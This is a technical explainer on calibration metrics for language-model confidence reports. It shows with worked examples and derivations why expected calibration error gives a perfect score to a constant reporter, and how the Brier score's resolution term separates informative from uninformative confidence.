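# Why expected calibration error can miss uninformative confidence, and which measures detect it

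## What expected calibration error and a reliability diagram measure

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes how closely the probabilities attached to a set of predictions match how often those predictions are right. A score of zero means that the two agree. Researchers developed ECE for classifiers, which sort inputs such as images, documents or patients into categories, and now also apply it to large language models.

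A *confidence report* is the number between 0 and 1 that a model attaches to an answer as its probability of being correct. These numbers should match the model's accuracy, so that about eight in ten answers given 0.8 are correct. Otherwise, users can't weigh the risk of acting on an answer against the effort of checking it. The numbers should also differ between correct and incorrect answers, so that users know which to check. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only whether confidence matches accuracy, so a model can have a perfect ECE even if its confidence reports don't help users find its mistakes.

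### Where confidence reports come from

A language model ordinarily computes probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one), not the probability that its answer is correct. Anyone who wants a single confidence score for an answer has to choose how to derive it from these probabilities.

The most direct way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the prompt contains the question, the model's own full response and a request for a score from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"), which the researchers divide by 100. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has the model pick one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each of which stands for a range 0.1 wide. Small changes to the prompt can affect the confidence a model reports. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident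 in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares two prompts that differ in whether the answer being judged comes from the model or from the user. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) report that models with chat training are significantly more confident when the answer appears as their own.

Token probabilities offer a second route. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, each given the tokens before it:

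$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The product of an answer's token probabilities gets smaller as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. An answer of five tokens with probability 0.9 each has a product of 0.59 and a length-adjusted value of 0.9, and either could serve as the confidence report. A variant called P(True) avoids the length problem by having the model judge whether a proposed answer is true or false. The confidence report is then the probability the model gives to the token for "true".

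Finally, one can ask the model the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as its confidence. If seven of ten answers agree, the confidence is 0.7. Since different wordings can express the same answer, researchers usually compare meanings rather than exact text. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compares what each approach requires. Stated confidence needs only the model's text and takes about as much compute as one answer. Token probabilities take the same compute but require access to the model's numerical output. Agreement among $k$ samples needs only text but takes $k$ times as much compute. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 versions of these approaches, of which 10 use token probabilities, 13 use consistency between answers and four use the model's own statements. Only 11 of the 27 work without access to the model's internals.

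These ways of obtaining a model's confidence do not give the same number for the same answer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among samples and internal probes (small classifiers that read a model's hidden activations) across 30 experimental settings, and concluded that they are not interchangeable measures of one quantity. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also warn that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Calibration is therefore more precisely a property of the *reporter*, meaning whatever produces the confidence reports, than of the model, since one model can have two reporters for the same set of answers.

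### Calibration and the ECE formula

A reporter is *calibrated* if, among the answers to which it gives confidence $c$, a fraction $c$ is correct, and if this holds for every value of $c$ it uses:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration of calibration, in which 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 are expected to be right. This condition applies to groups of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and cannot show that 0.8 was the proper confidence for it.

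The natural measure of failure is the average distance between the two sides of the equation. With real data nobody can compute it directly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and a test set may hold just one answer at 0.8137. The usual remedy is to pool answers with similar confidence. Guo and colleagues cut the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width, where bin $m$ holds the answers with confidence above $(m-1)/M$ and up to $m/M$. Write $B_m$ for the answers in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ for their number, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ for the share of them that are correct, $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ for their mean confidence and $n$ for the total number of answers. Then

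$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Expected calibration error sums the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers, so a bin with few answers has little effect. Because the gaps are absolute, overconfidence in one bin cannot cancel underconfidence in another.

Errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose 100 answers have confidence 0.82 and 88 of them are right, while another 100 have confidence 0.88 and 82 of them are right. Confidence is 0.06 too low in the first set and 0.06 too high in the second. With ten bins, both sets fall in the same bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the gap is zero. Narrower bins would separate the two sets but hold fewer answers, which makes the observed accuracy in each bin noisier. If the true accuracy is 0.8, observed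 accuracy typically differs from it by about 0.04 in a bin of 100 answers and by about 0.13 in a bin of ten. Even perfectly calibrated confidence will therefore usually have some ECE on a finite test set, and the value depends partly on the number of bins.

Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced expected calibration error (ECE) in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, using ten bins, together with maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. Later papers usually cite *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), by the same researchers. Their classifiers predicted yes-or-no outcomes, so they compared the predicted probability of "yes" with the share of cases where the outcome was "yes". Guo and colleagues studied problems with many categories and compared confidence in the chosen category with accuracy, a form that also applies to a language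 model's answers. They made ECE, with 15 bins, their primary measure, and found that a modern image classifier could be more accurate than an old one but much worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5 per cent, against 4.9 per cent for a five-layer design from the 1990s.

### Building a reliability diagram

ECE summarizes a reliability diagram, a kind of plot much older than the ECE formula. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents a software tool for inspecting these diagrams, traces them to a table that Hallenbeck used in 1920 to assess rain forecasts. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) records that the US National Weather Service has routinely issued probabilities of rain since 1965.

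Their own experiments show the simplest form of this check. Forecasters in Denver gave 132 temperature ranges that they thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the day's high or the night's low. The observed temperature fell inside 60 of them, or 45 per cent. They also gave wider ranges with a stated chance of 75 per cent, and the temperature fell inside 97 of those, or 73 per cent. Four years later, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), the same pair concluded that forecasters can make such statements reliably. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) cites their 1977 work for the *reliability diagram*, which shows the same comparison at every level of confidence.

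To draw one for a language model:

1. Sort the answers into bins by confidence.
2. For each bin that holds any answers, compute the mean confidence and the accuracy.
3. Plot one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical.
4. Draw the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

A calibrated reporter's points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than the stated confidence, and a point above it indicates underconfidence. The vertical distance from a point to the diagonal is that bin's gap in the ECE formula, so ECE is the average of these distances, weighted by bin size.

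The diagram leaves out the weights. As Guo and colleagues note, it does not show how many answers each point represents, so a point far from the diagonal may represent half the test set or only four answers. Forecasters therefore commonly print a histogram of the confidence values alongside it. The histogram is easy to overlook, but it shows whether a reporter uses a wide range of confidence values or only a few.

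A reliability diagram also depends on the choice of bins. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and gets three drastically different diagrams. It proposes an algorithm that chooses the bins from the data, assuming that the true frequency never falls as the forecast probability rises. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) keeps the bins and adds bars to show how far each point could stray by chance if the forecasts were calibrated. Both methods address problems in estimating calibration without changing what the diagonal means, so the difficulty with uninformative confidence would remain even if every bin held a million answers.

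### Three reporters, one set of answers

An invented example shows that difficulty without noise. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, so its *base rate*, its overall accuracy on the question set, is 0.70. The questions fall into two groups. The model gets 540 of 600 right in group H (0.90 accuracy) and 160 of 400 right in group L (0.40 accuracy). Three reporters each assign confidence to these same answers.

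| Reporter | Confidence on H (accuracy 0.90) | Confidence on L (accuracy 0.40) | ECE, ten equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.194 |

Reporter A is a *constant reporter*, meaning it gives every answer the same confidence. All 1,000 answers fall into one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the single gap is zero. Its reliability diagram is one point on the diagonal, at (0.70, 0.70).

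Reporter B's answers fall into two bins. The 600 answers in H have a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the 400 in L have a mean confidence of 0.40 and an accuracy of 0.40. The gap between confidence and accuracy is zero in both bins, so both points on the reliability diagram lie on the diagonal.

For reporter C the sum is

$$0.6 \times |0.90 - 0.99| + 0.4 \times |0.40 - 0.75| = 0.054 + 0.140 = 0.194.$$

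C is overconfident at both of its points, which lie below the diagonal by 0.09 at the right-hand edge and by 0.35 at confidence 0.75. Its mean confidence is 0.894, but only 70 per cent of its answers are right. A user who took its 0.75 at face value would expect 75 per cent of the answers in group L to be right, when only 40 per cent are.

Yet B and C give their lower number to exactly the same answers, so someone who used confidence only to decide which answers to check first would do equally well with either. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues reported a similar case in their 2015 paper. On simulated data, one classifier separated the two outcomes almost perfectly, with an accuracy of 0.99, but still had an ECE of 0.14. They listed ECE among their measures of calibration and used separate measures for *discrimination*, which for confidence reports means how well confidence separates correct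 answers from wrong ones, regardless of the numbers used.

Later writing does not always distinguish calibration from the ability to flag errors. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense open their case for reporting calibration with two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, only one of which has confidence that flags its errors, and they name calibration as the difference. By the definition they give a page later, it need not be, because a model that gives every answer 0.9 confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time is calibrated but flags no errors. They make the same point about a model that, like reporter A, always gives 0.7 confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time.

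Group L holds 240 of the model's 300 errors. Reporter B's confidence identifies that group and reporter A's does not, yet both have the best possible ECE. Does this tie depend on the round numbers in this example, or does any constant reporter achieve the same ECE if its one number matches the base rate?

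## Why a constant confidence report can have zero calibration error

A reporter that always gives the base rate as its confidence has an ECE of zero, whatever the base rate and however confidence is divided into bins. The tie between reporters A and B therefore does not depend on the round numbers in the example.

To prove this, let a reporter give confidence $c$ to all $n$ answers, and let $a$ be the share of them that are correct. However one cuts the range from 0 to 1, the value $c$ lies in exactly one bin. That bin holds all $n$ answers and the others hold none, so the ECE sum has a single term:

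$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{n}{n}\,|a - c| = |a - c|.$$

The gap is zero when $c = a$. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, give a version without bins. If confidence never varies, knowing it adds nothing, and accuracy given the confidence is simply overall accuracy:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = P(\text{correct}) = c.$$

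So the zero is not an error of measurement. A constant reporter set to the base rate satisfies the definition of calibration exactly.

ECE is therefore not a strictly proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a score to probability reports based on outcomes. It is *proper* if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a worse one. Suppose each answer in group H has a 0.90 chance of being right and each answer in group L has a 0.40 chance. Reporter B gives these true probabilities and reporter A ignores them, yet both have an ECE of zero, the lowest possible value.

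### Reports that vary within one bin

Confidence reports are rarely exactly constant, but binning extends the result to nearly constant ones. If every confidence value falls in the same bin, ECE reduces to the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, $|a - \bar{c}|$, so variation around that mean has no effect.

That variation can even be in the wrong direction. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins, one of which runs from 0.667 to 0.733. Suppose a reporter gives 0.68 to the answers in H and 0.73 to those in L. Both values fall in that bin, and the mean confidence is $0.6 \times 0.68 + 0.4 \times 0.73 = 0.70$, which equals the model's accuracy. ECE is therefore zero, although the reporter gives higher confidence to the group in which the model is mostly wrong. With ten bins, the two values fall on either side of a boundary, the gaps are 0.22 and 0.33, and ECE rises to 0.264. *Theoretical Foundations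 of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that binned ECE never exceeds the unbinned quantity and warns that it can be far smaller. Finer bins would give this reporter a nonzero ECE, but A's would remain zero because no set of bins can split a single value.

The same cancellation yields a lower bound. For any reporter with mean confidence $\bar{c}$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr| \;\ge\; |a - \bar{c}|,$$

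and a constant reporter set to $\bar{c}$ attains the bound. Replacing every report with the average report therefore never raises ECE, on any sample. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove this for ECE and for several newer calibration measures. Reporter C shows how little the replacement can matter: a constant reporter at C's mean confidence of 0.894 has the same ECE as C, 0.194, without separating the two groups.

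### Recalibration can produce a constant

*Recalibration* uses held-out data to adjust confidence numbers after the fact so that they match observed accuracy. Whenever the original signal is uninformative, this produces a constant reporter, even if nobody intended to build one.

Let $s$ be a raw confidence signal. A recalibration method fits a function of $s$ to predict whether each answer is correct, and the function that minimizes expected squared error or logarithmic loss is $P(\text{correct} \mid s)$. If $s$ is unrelated to correctness, this probability equals the base rate for every value of $s$. In the running example, histogram binning, which replaces each report with the held-out accuracy of its bin, therefore gives roughly 0.70 in every bin. Platt scaling, which fits the curve $1/(1+e^{-(ws+b)})$, gives a slope $w$ near zero and an intercept $b$ near $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$,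 which also corresponds to a confidence of 0.70. Both methods have worked correctly, since 0.70 is the best estimate possible from an uninformative signal.

Chidambaram and Ge compared an extreme version of this mechanism with serious methods. Their "mean replacement" replaces the model's confidence in each prediction with a single number, the model's accuracy on a calibration set. They tested it on a vision transformer, a widely used image classifier, with 10,000 ImageNet images for calibration and 40,000 for testing. The table shows their results as percentages. ACE is a variant of ECE with adaptive bins, and SmoothECE uses smoothing instead of bins.

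| Version | Accuracy | ECE | ACE | SmoothECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 85.14 | 9.42 | 9.44 | 9.44 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14 | 2.59 | 5.46 | 2.60 | 21.95 |
| Histogram binning | 82.03 | 5.06 | 11.97 | 4.03 | 27.17 |
| Isotonic regression | 83.82 | 4.53 | 8.13 | 4.48 | 24.13 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 27.51 |

Mean replacement scores best on all three calibration measures by a wide margin, and it leaves accuracy unchanged because it never changes the predicted category. Its remaining calibration error of 0.18 is no more than chance would produce, since accuracy on 10,000 images typically differs from accuracy on another 40,000 by about 0.3 percentage points even for the same model.

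Only the Brier score (here computed over all the categories) and the negative log-likelihood got worse. This is partly because mean replacement spreads the leftover probability evenly over all the categories the model did not pick, a choice that doesn't affect the ECE result. Chidambaram and Ge also list influential papers that report accuracy and ECE with few or no other measures, including early work on language models for question answering. They do not dispute those papers' findings, but they object that a reader who saw only accuracy and ECE could not have told a real improvement from mean replacement.

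Language models provide less extreme examples. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, train a small network to turn a raw uncertainty score into a probability of correctness. On the science questions of the SciQ dataset, this cut the ECE of P(True) for the model Gemma-2-9B from 38.1 to 2.6 per cent, but the score still separated correct answers from wrong ones at about chance level. They state that remapping a single score cannot add information the score lacks, and they had to combine two scores to get more.

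### Sampling error favours the constant

On a finite test set, a constant confidence report can have a lower ECE than a calibrated reporter whose confidence varies. Chance gaps between confidence and accuracy bias even a calibrated reporter's ECE upwards, usually more so when its answers fill more bins. *V-ECE* (2026) attributes this bias to using the same answers twice, first to estimate the accuracy in a bin and then to measure how far confidence is from that estimate.

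A normal approximation gives the size of the effect. Suppose a calibrated reporter puts a share $w_m$ of $n$ answers in bin $m$, where the true accuracy is $p_m$. The observed gap has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_m(1-p_m)/(n w_m)}$, and the average absolute value of a normal deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ standard deviations. Weighting the bins by size gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\;\sum_m \sqrt{w_m\,p_m(1-p_m)}.$$

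For 1,000 questions drawn at random the formula gives these values:

| Base rate | Reporter | Occupied bins | Expected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | A (constant at 0.70) | 1 | 0.012 |
| 0.70 | B (0.90 and 0.40) | 2 | 0.014 |
| 0.50 | Constant at 0.50 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 0.50 | Calibrated, spread evenly over ten bins | 10 | 0.032 |

All four reporters are perfectly calibrated, yet the most informative one has the worst expected score. A scores only slightly better than B, but on a test set with exactly 600 answers from H and 400 from L, B's mean confidence is 0.70, so by the triangle inequality A's ECE cannot exceed B's on any draw. In the lower half of the table, even a reporter that always gives 0.52 when accuracy is 0.50 has a lower expected ECE (about 0.022) than the calibrated reporter with ten occupied bins (0.032). ECE computed on a sample is therefore not proper even in the weaker sense,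 because reporting the true probabilities does not give the best expected score.

*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rates. With $m$ bins, a reporter that gives the true probabilities has sampling error of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, while a constant's is of order $\sqrt{1/n}$. The error with ten bins should therefore be up to $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times the error with one. The factor in the table is 2.5, because accuracy near 0 or 1 varies less from sample to sample. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) finds the same dependence on accuracy for a squared version of ECE, whose bias shrinks as accuracy rises above 50 per cent. B's second bin adds so little sampling error for the same reason, since most of B's answers are in H, where accuracy is 0.90.

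The effect is extreme when calibration error is computed without bins. Hartline and colleagues consider questions whose true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. A reporter that states each probability exactly almost never repeats a value, so each group of answers with the same reported value contains one answer, and its accuracy is either 0 or 1. The measured error is therefore at least 1/3 however many questions there are, while the error for a constant report of 0.5 shrinks towards zero as the number of questions grows.

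Simulations confirm that the bias matters at realistic sizes. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) generated data from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence scores followed those of a real image classifier. They computed binned calibration error, using squared gaps and 15 equal-width bins, on a million simulated test sets. The measured error was systematically large although the true error was zero, and the bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. The bias also affected which of three recalibration methods would be selected for each of ten real classifiers. Ordinary binned error selected the same method as their best estimate of the true calibration error for three classifiers, and a version that chooses the number of bins from the data did so for seven.

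*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) explains that cancellation inside bins instead biases the result downwards. Both effects depend on the number of bins, so the ranking of two models can too. Lu and colleagues compared versions of a small image classifier trained on different subsets of CIFAR-100. When they increased the number of bins from 5 to 2,000, the relation between calibration error and predictive quality reversed.

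Some estimators subtract the expected noise, and Roelofs and colleagues recommend one for well-calibrated models. In the running example, a successful correction would bring the estimates for both A and B back to about zero, which would remove the constant's advantage but leave the two tied.

### Counts in a reliability diagram

When a plot prints the number of answers at each point, a constant reporter is easy to recognize because one point holds every answer. Without those counts, a few answers with other confidence values are enough to hide that a reporter is nearly constant. For example, two calibrated reporters might both use the confidence values 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 on 1,000 answers, 700 of them correct.

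| Confidence and accuracy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, evenly spread reporter | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Answers, nearly constant reporter | 10 | 10 | 960 | 10 | 10 |

Both diagrams have the same five points on the diagonal. The evenly spread reporter identifies 200 answers that are certainly right and 400 that are no better than a coin toss. The nearly constant reporter reports 0.7 for 96 per cent of the answers. Chidambaram and Ge call leaving out a plot of how the confidence values are distributed a common pitfall, and they always include one in their own diagrams.

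A histogram with one tall bar shows that the confidence does not separate correct answers from incorrect ones, but it doesn't show why the values are concentrated. If every question had a 0.70 chance of a correct answer, a constant 0.70 would be the best possible report. Showing that a better report was possible requires other evidence, such as a second reporter whose confidence does separate the answers.

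### When accuracy changes and the constant does not

A constant confidence has zero ECE only on a question set where accuracy equals that constant. Suppose the share of group L rises from 40 to 80 per cent, while the model's accuracy within each group stays the same. Overall accuracy falls to $0.2 \times 0.90 + 0.8 \times 0.40 = 0.50$. Reporter A still gives 0.70, so its ECE is now 0.20. Reporter B's ECE is still zero, because its confidence matches the accuracy within each group. Computing ECE separately for H and L reveals A's miscalibration even at the original shares, with gaps of 0.20 for H and 0.30 for L, but this requires knowing the groups in advance.

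This check has limits. If the model became worse at the questions within each group, B would be miscalibrated too. And refitting the constant on the new questions brings its ECE back to zero.

Srey and colleagues' tests across datasets fit this pattern. The average ECE on SciQ was 6.5 per cent when they fitted the recalibration function on SciQ, 13.3 per cent when they fitted it on TriviaQA, and 18.8 per cent when they fitted it on PopQA. Many of their scores carried some information, so the result shows that fitted confidence values in general, not only constant ones, can become less well calibrated on a different question set.

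### Calibration without knowledge of the weather

Forecasting theorists knew long before language models that calibration does not require knowledge. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate this with weather that is always rainy on odd days and dry on even days. One forecaster gives a 100 per cent chance of rain on odd days and 0 per cent on even days. Another says 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated over any even number of days, but only the first helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

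They add a forecaster who says 75 per cent on odd days and 25 per cent on even days, and who has fully recognized the pattern but has a calibration gap of 0.25 every day. Hartline and colleagues use the same numbers to show that calibration is an awkward target, because ECE can rise as forecasts move towards the truth. The 75/25 forecasts lie halfway between the constant 50 per cent and the perfect forecasts, so a forecaster moving from the constant to the truth has an ECE of zero at the start, 0.25 halfway and zero at the end.

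Replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the days that received it corrects the 75/25 forecaster, because 75 becomes 100 and 25 becomes 0. The same correction leaves the constant forecaster's 50 unchanged. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can make such corrections day by day, using only the past frequency of rain for each forecast value. They call this "calibeating", because the corrected forecasts beat the originals' Brier score by at least the original calibration error, up to a term that vanishes over time. The correction does not remove the variation in weather among days with the same forecast, which Foster and Hart call the *refinement score*. They treat a low refinement score as the mark of expertise, and *Proper Calibeating* (2026) keeps that interpretation.

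A constant forecaster needs to know the base rate to be calibrated, but Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can achieve calibration without knowing it. As Foster and Hart describe the result, a forecaster with no meteorological knowledge can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. The procedure has to choose its forecasts partly at random, because an opponent could defeat any predictable rule by making it rain exactly when the forecast is 50 per cent or less. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 0.5. Foster and Hart cite Dawid's 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, among others, for the need for randomness.

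This is a more serious problem for testing forecasters than the constant report, because passing a calibration test over a long enough period doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about the weather, even how often it rains. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) discusses the related problem of incentives and cites earlier evidence that forecasters can lower their ECE by predicting according to the past. Foster and Hart regard calibration as a useful property of forecasts but a poor test of expertise.

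### Equal-mass and smooth versions of ECE

Several variants of ECE repair its dependence on bins. None of them separates A from B once the test set is large.

*Equal-mass* binning puts the same number of answers in each bin, which Roelofs and colleagues found less biased than using bins of equal width. For a constant reporter, the result depends on how the software treats ties. If equal values stay together, A again has a single bin. If the software splits ties at random, A's answers fall into ten bins of 100, each with a true accuracy of 0.70, and its expected ECE at 1,000 questions rises to about 0.037. B's is about 0.030, because accuracy varies less within its two groups. A now has the higher ECE, reversing the earlier order, but both values come entirely from sampling noise and shrink towards zero as the test set grows.

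*Smooth calibration error* dispenses with bins. It multiplies each difference between confidence and correctness by a weight $w(c_i)$, takes the average, and searches for the largest result among all weight functions that lie between $-1$ and 1 and change no faster than confidence itself. With $y_i = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\mathrm{smCE} = \max_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(c_i)\,(c_i - y_i).$$

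When every $c_i$ equals $c$, all answers have the same weight and the expression reduces to $|c - a|$, as ECE does. This agrees with Chidambaram and Ge's experiment, in which mean replacement scored 0.18 on ECE, ACE and SmoothECE.

Hartline and colleagues designed a measure whose expected error is always lowest when the reporter gives true probabilities. It splits the answers into two groups at a random confidence threshold, sums the differences between confidence and correctness in each group, squares the two sums, adds them and divides by $n^2$. Because it does not divide by the size of each group, pooling answers does not lower the error. For a calibrated reporter, the expected value is the average of $c(1-c)$ divided by $n$, which at 1,000 questions is 0.00021 for A and 0.00015 for B. B, the informative reporter, now has the lower expected error, but the difference shrinks toward zero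 as $n$ grows.

Lu and colleagues extended the approach to confidence in a chosen answer and had to add a small penalty for wrong answers. Without the penalty, a model could lower its expected error by switching from an answer with a 0.6 chance of being right to one with a 0.05 chance, because the second answer's outcome is easier to predict.

The common limit follows from a requirement that theorists place on calibration measures. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) defines a reporter's true calibration error as its distance from the nearest calibrated reporter, and requires any good measure to be small whenever this distance is small, a property called *robust completeness*. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) states the condition as an upper bound on the measure, equal to a constant times some positive power of the distance. A reporter that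 always gives the base rate is calibrated, so its distance is zero and every measure that meets the condition must give it zero.

A measure that separates A from B on large samples must therefore violate this requirement. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that proper scoring rules need not satisfy it. One such rule, squared error, can stay well above zero for a calibrated reporter no matter how many answers are collected.

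## The Brier score and its resolution term

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness. If $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. A correct answer with confidence 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong answer with the same confidence adds 0.81. Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts in 1950.

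Unlike ECE, the Brier score is strictly proper. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being correct and its confidence is $c$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (c-q)^2,$$

which is lowest only when $c = q$. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that the cost of an error in $c$ does not depend on $q$: a report that is off by 0.1 always adds 0.01 to the expected score. Reporter A's 0.70 is 0.20 too low for group H and 0.30 too high for group L, so A scores $0.6 \times 0.20^2 + 0.4 \times 0.30^2 = 0.06$ worse than B. The scores are 0.210 for A and 0.150 for B, which breaks the tie that ECE leaves.

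These scores are not comparable with the Brier scores in Chidambaram and Ge's image experiment, which sum over every category.

### Murphy's decomposition

*A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) shows that the Brier score is the sum of three terms. Suppose a reporter uses $K$ distinct confidence values. Group $k$ contains the answers with confidence $c_k$. These make up a share $w_k$ of all answers, and a fraction $a_k$ of them are correct. The base rate is $a$.

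Within group $k$, write each difference as $c_k - y_i = (c_k - a_k) + (a_k - y_i)$. Squaring this and averaging over the group removes the cross term, because $y_i$ averages $a_k$. The average of $(a_k - y_i)^2$ is $a_k(1-a_k)$, so the group's mean squared difference is

$$(c_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k).$$

Averaging the second part over all groups gives

$$\sum_k w_k\,a_k(1-a_k) = a - \sum_k w_k a_k^2 = a(1-a) - \sum_k w_k (a_k - a)^2,$$

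and therefore

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

*Uncertainty* depends only on the model's accuracy. It equals the Brier score the model would get if it always reported that accuracy as its confidence, and it peaks at 0.25 when half the answers are right.

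*Reliability* is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better despite the name. ECE averages the absolute values of the same gaps with the same weights, so when both use the same groups, one is zero exactly when the other is. ECE has no counterpart to the other two terms. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) recommends taking the square root of a squared miscalibration term like this one, which puts it back on the probability scale. For reporter C, the root is 0.232 and ECE is 0.194. The root is never smaller than ECE because squaring gives large gaps more weight.

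*Resolution* is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the base rate. It enters the Brier score with a minus sign, so higher resolution is better. A constant reporter has only one group, whose accuracy is the base rate, so its resolution is zero. Resolution reaches its maximum, which equals the uncertainty term, when every group is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

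Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a more practical interpretation of the terms, based on recalibration. The simplest form of recalibration replaces each report with the accuracy of its group. Reliability is how much this lowers the Brier score, and resolution is how much lower the recalibrated score is than the score from always reporting the base rate.

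### The terms for the three reporters

| Reporter | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.150 |
| C | 0.194 | 0.054 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.204 |

All three have the same uncertainty because they report on the same answers. B and C have the same resolution, $0.6 \times 0.20^2 + 0.4 \times 0.30^2 = 0.06$, because they sort those answers into the same groups. C's reliability is $0.6 \times 0.09^2 + 0.4 \times 0.35^2 = 0.054$. Recalibrating C turns it into B and lowers its score from 0.204 to 0.150, while recalibrating A changes nothing. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) states that, in general, recalibration can improve only the reliability term.

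C has a slightly better Brier score than A, although its ECE is far worse. If C gave group L 0.78 instead of 0.75, its Brier score would rise to 0.213, which is worse than A's. The Brier score can therefore favour a constant reporter over one that separates the answers well but is badly overconfident.

The logarithmic score averages $-\log_2$ of the probability given to what happened, and it penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A scores 0.88 and C scores 0.95, so A does better on this measure. Bröcker showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score splits into terms like Murphy's, and that a better-informed forecaster gains through the resolution term. For the logarithmic score, resolution is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces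 uncertainty about whether the answer is right. It is 0 bits for A and about 0.21 bits for both B and C. The two scores therefore rank A and C differently overall, but C has the higher resolution under both.

### Refinement and sharpness

Forecasting theorists also use the terms *refinement* and *sharpness*, which overlap with resolution but are not the same.

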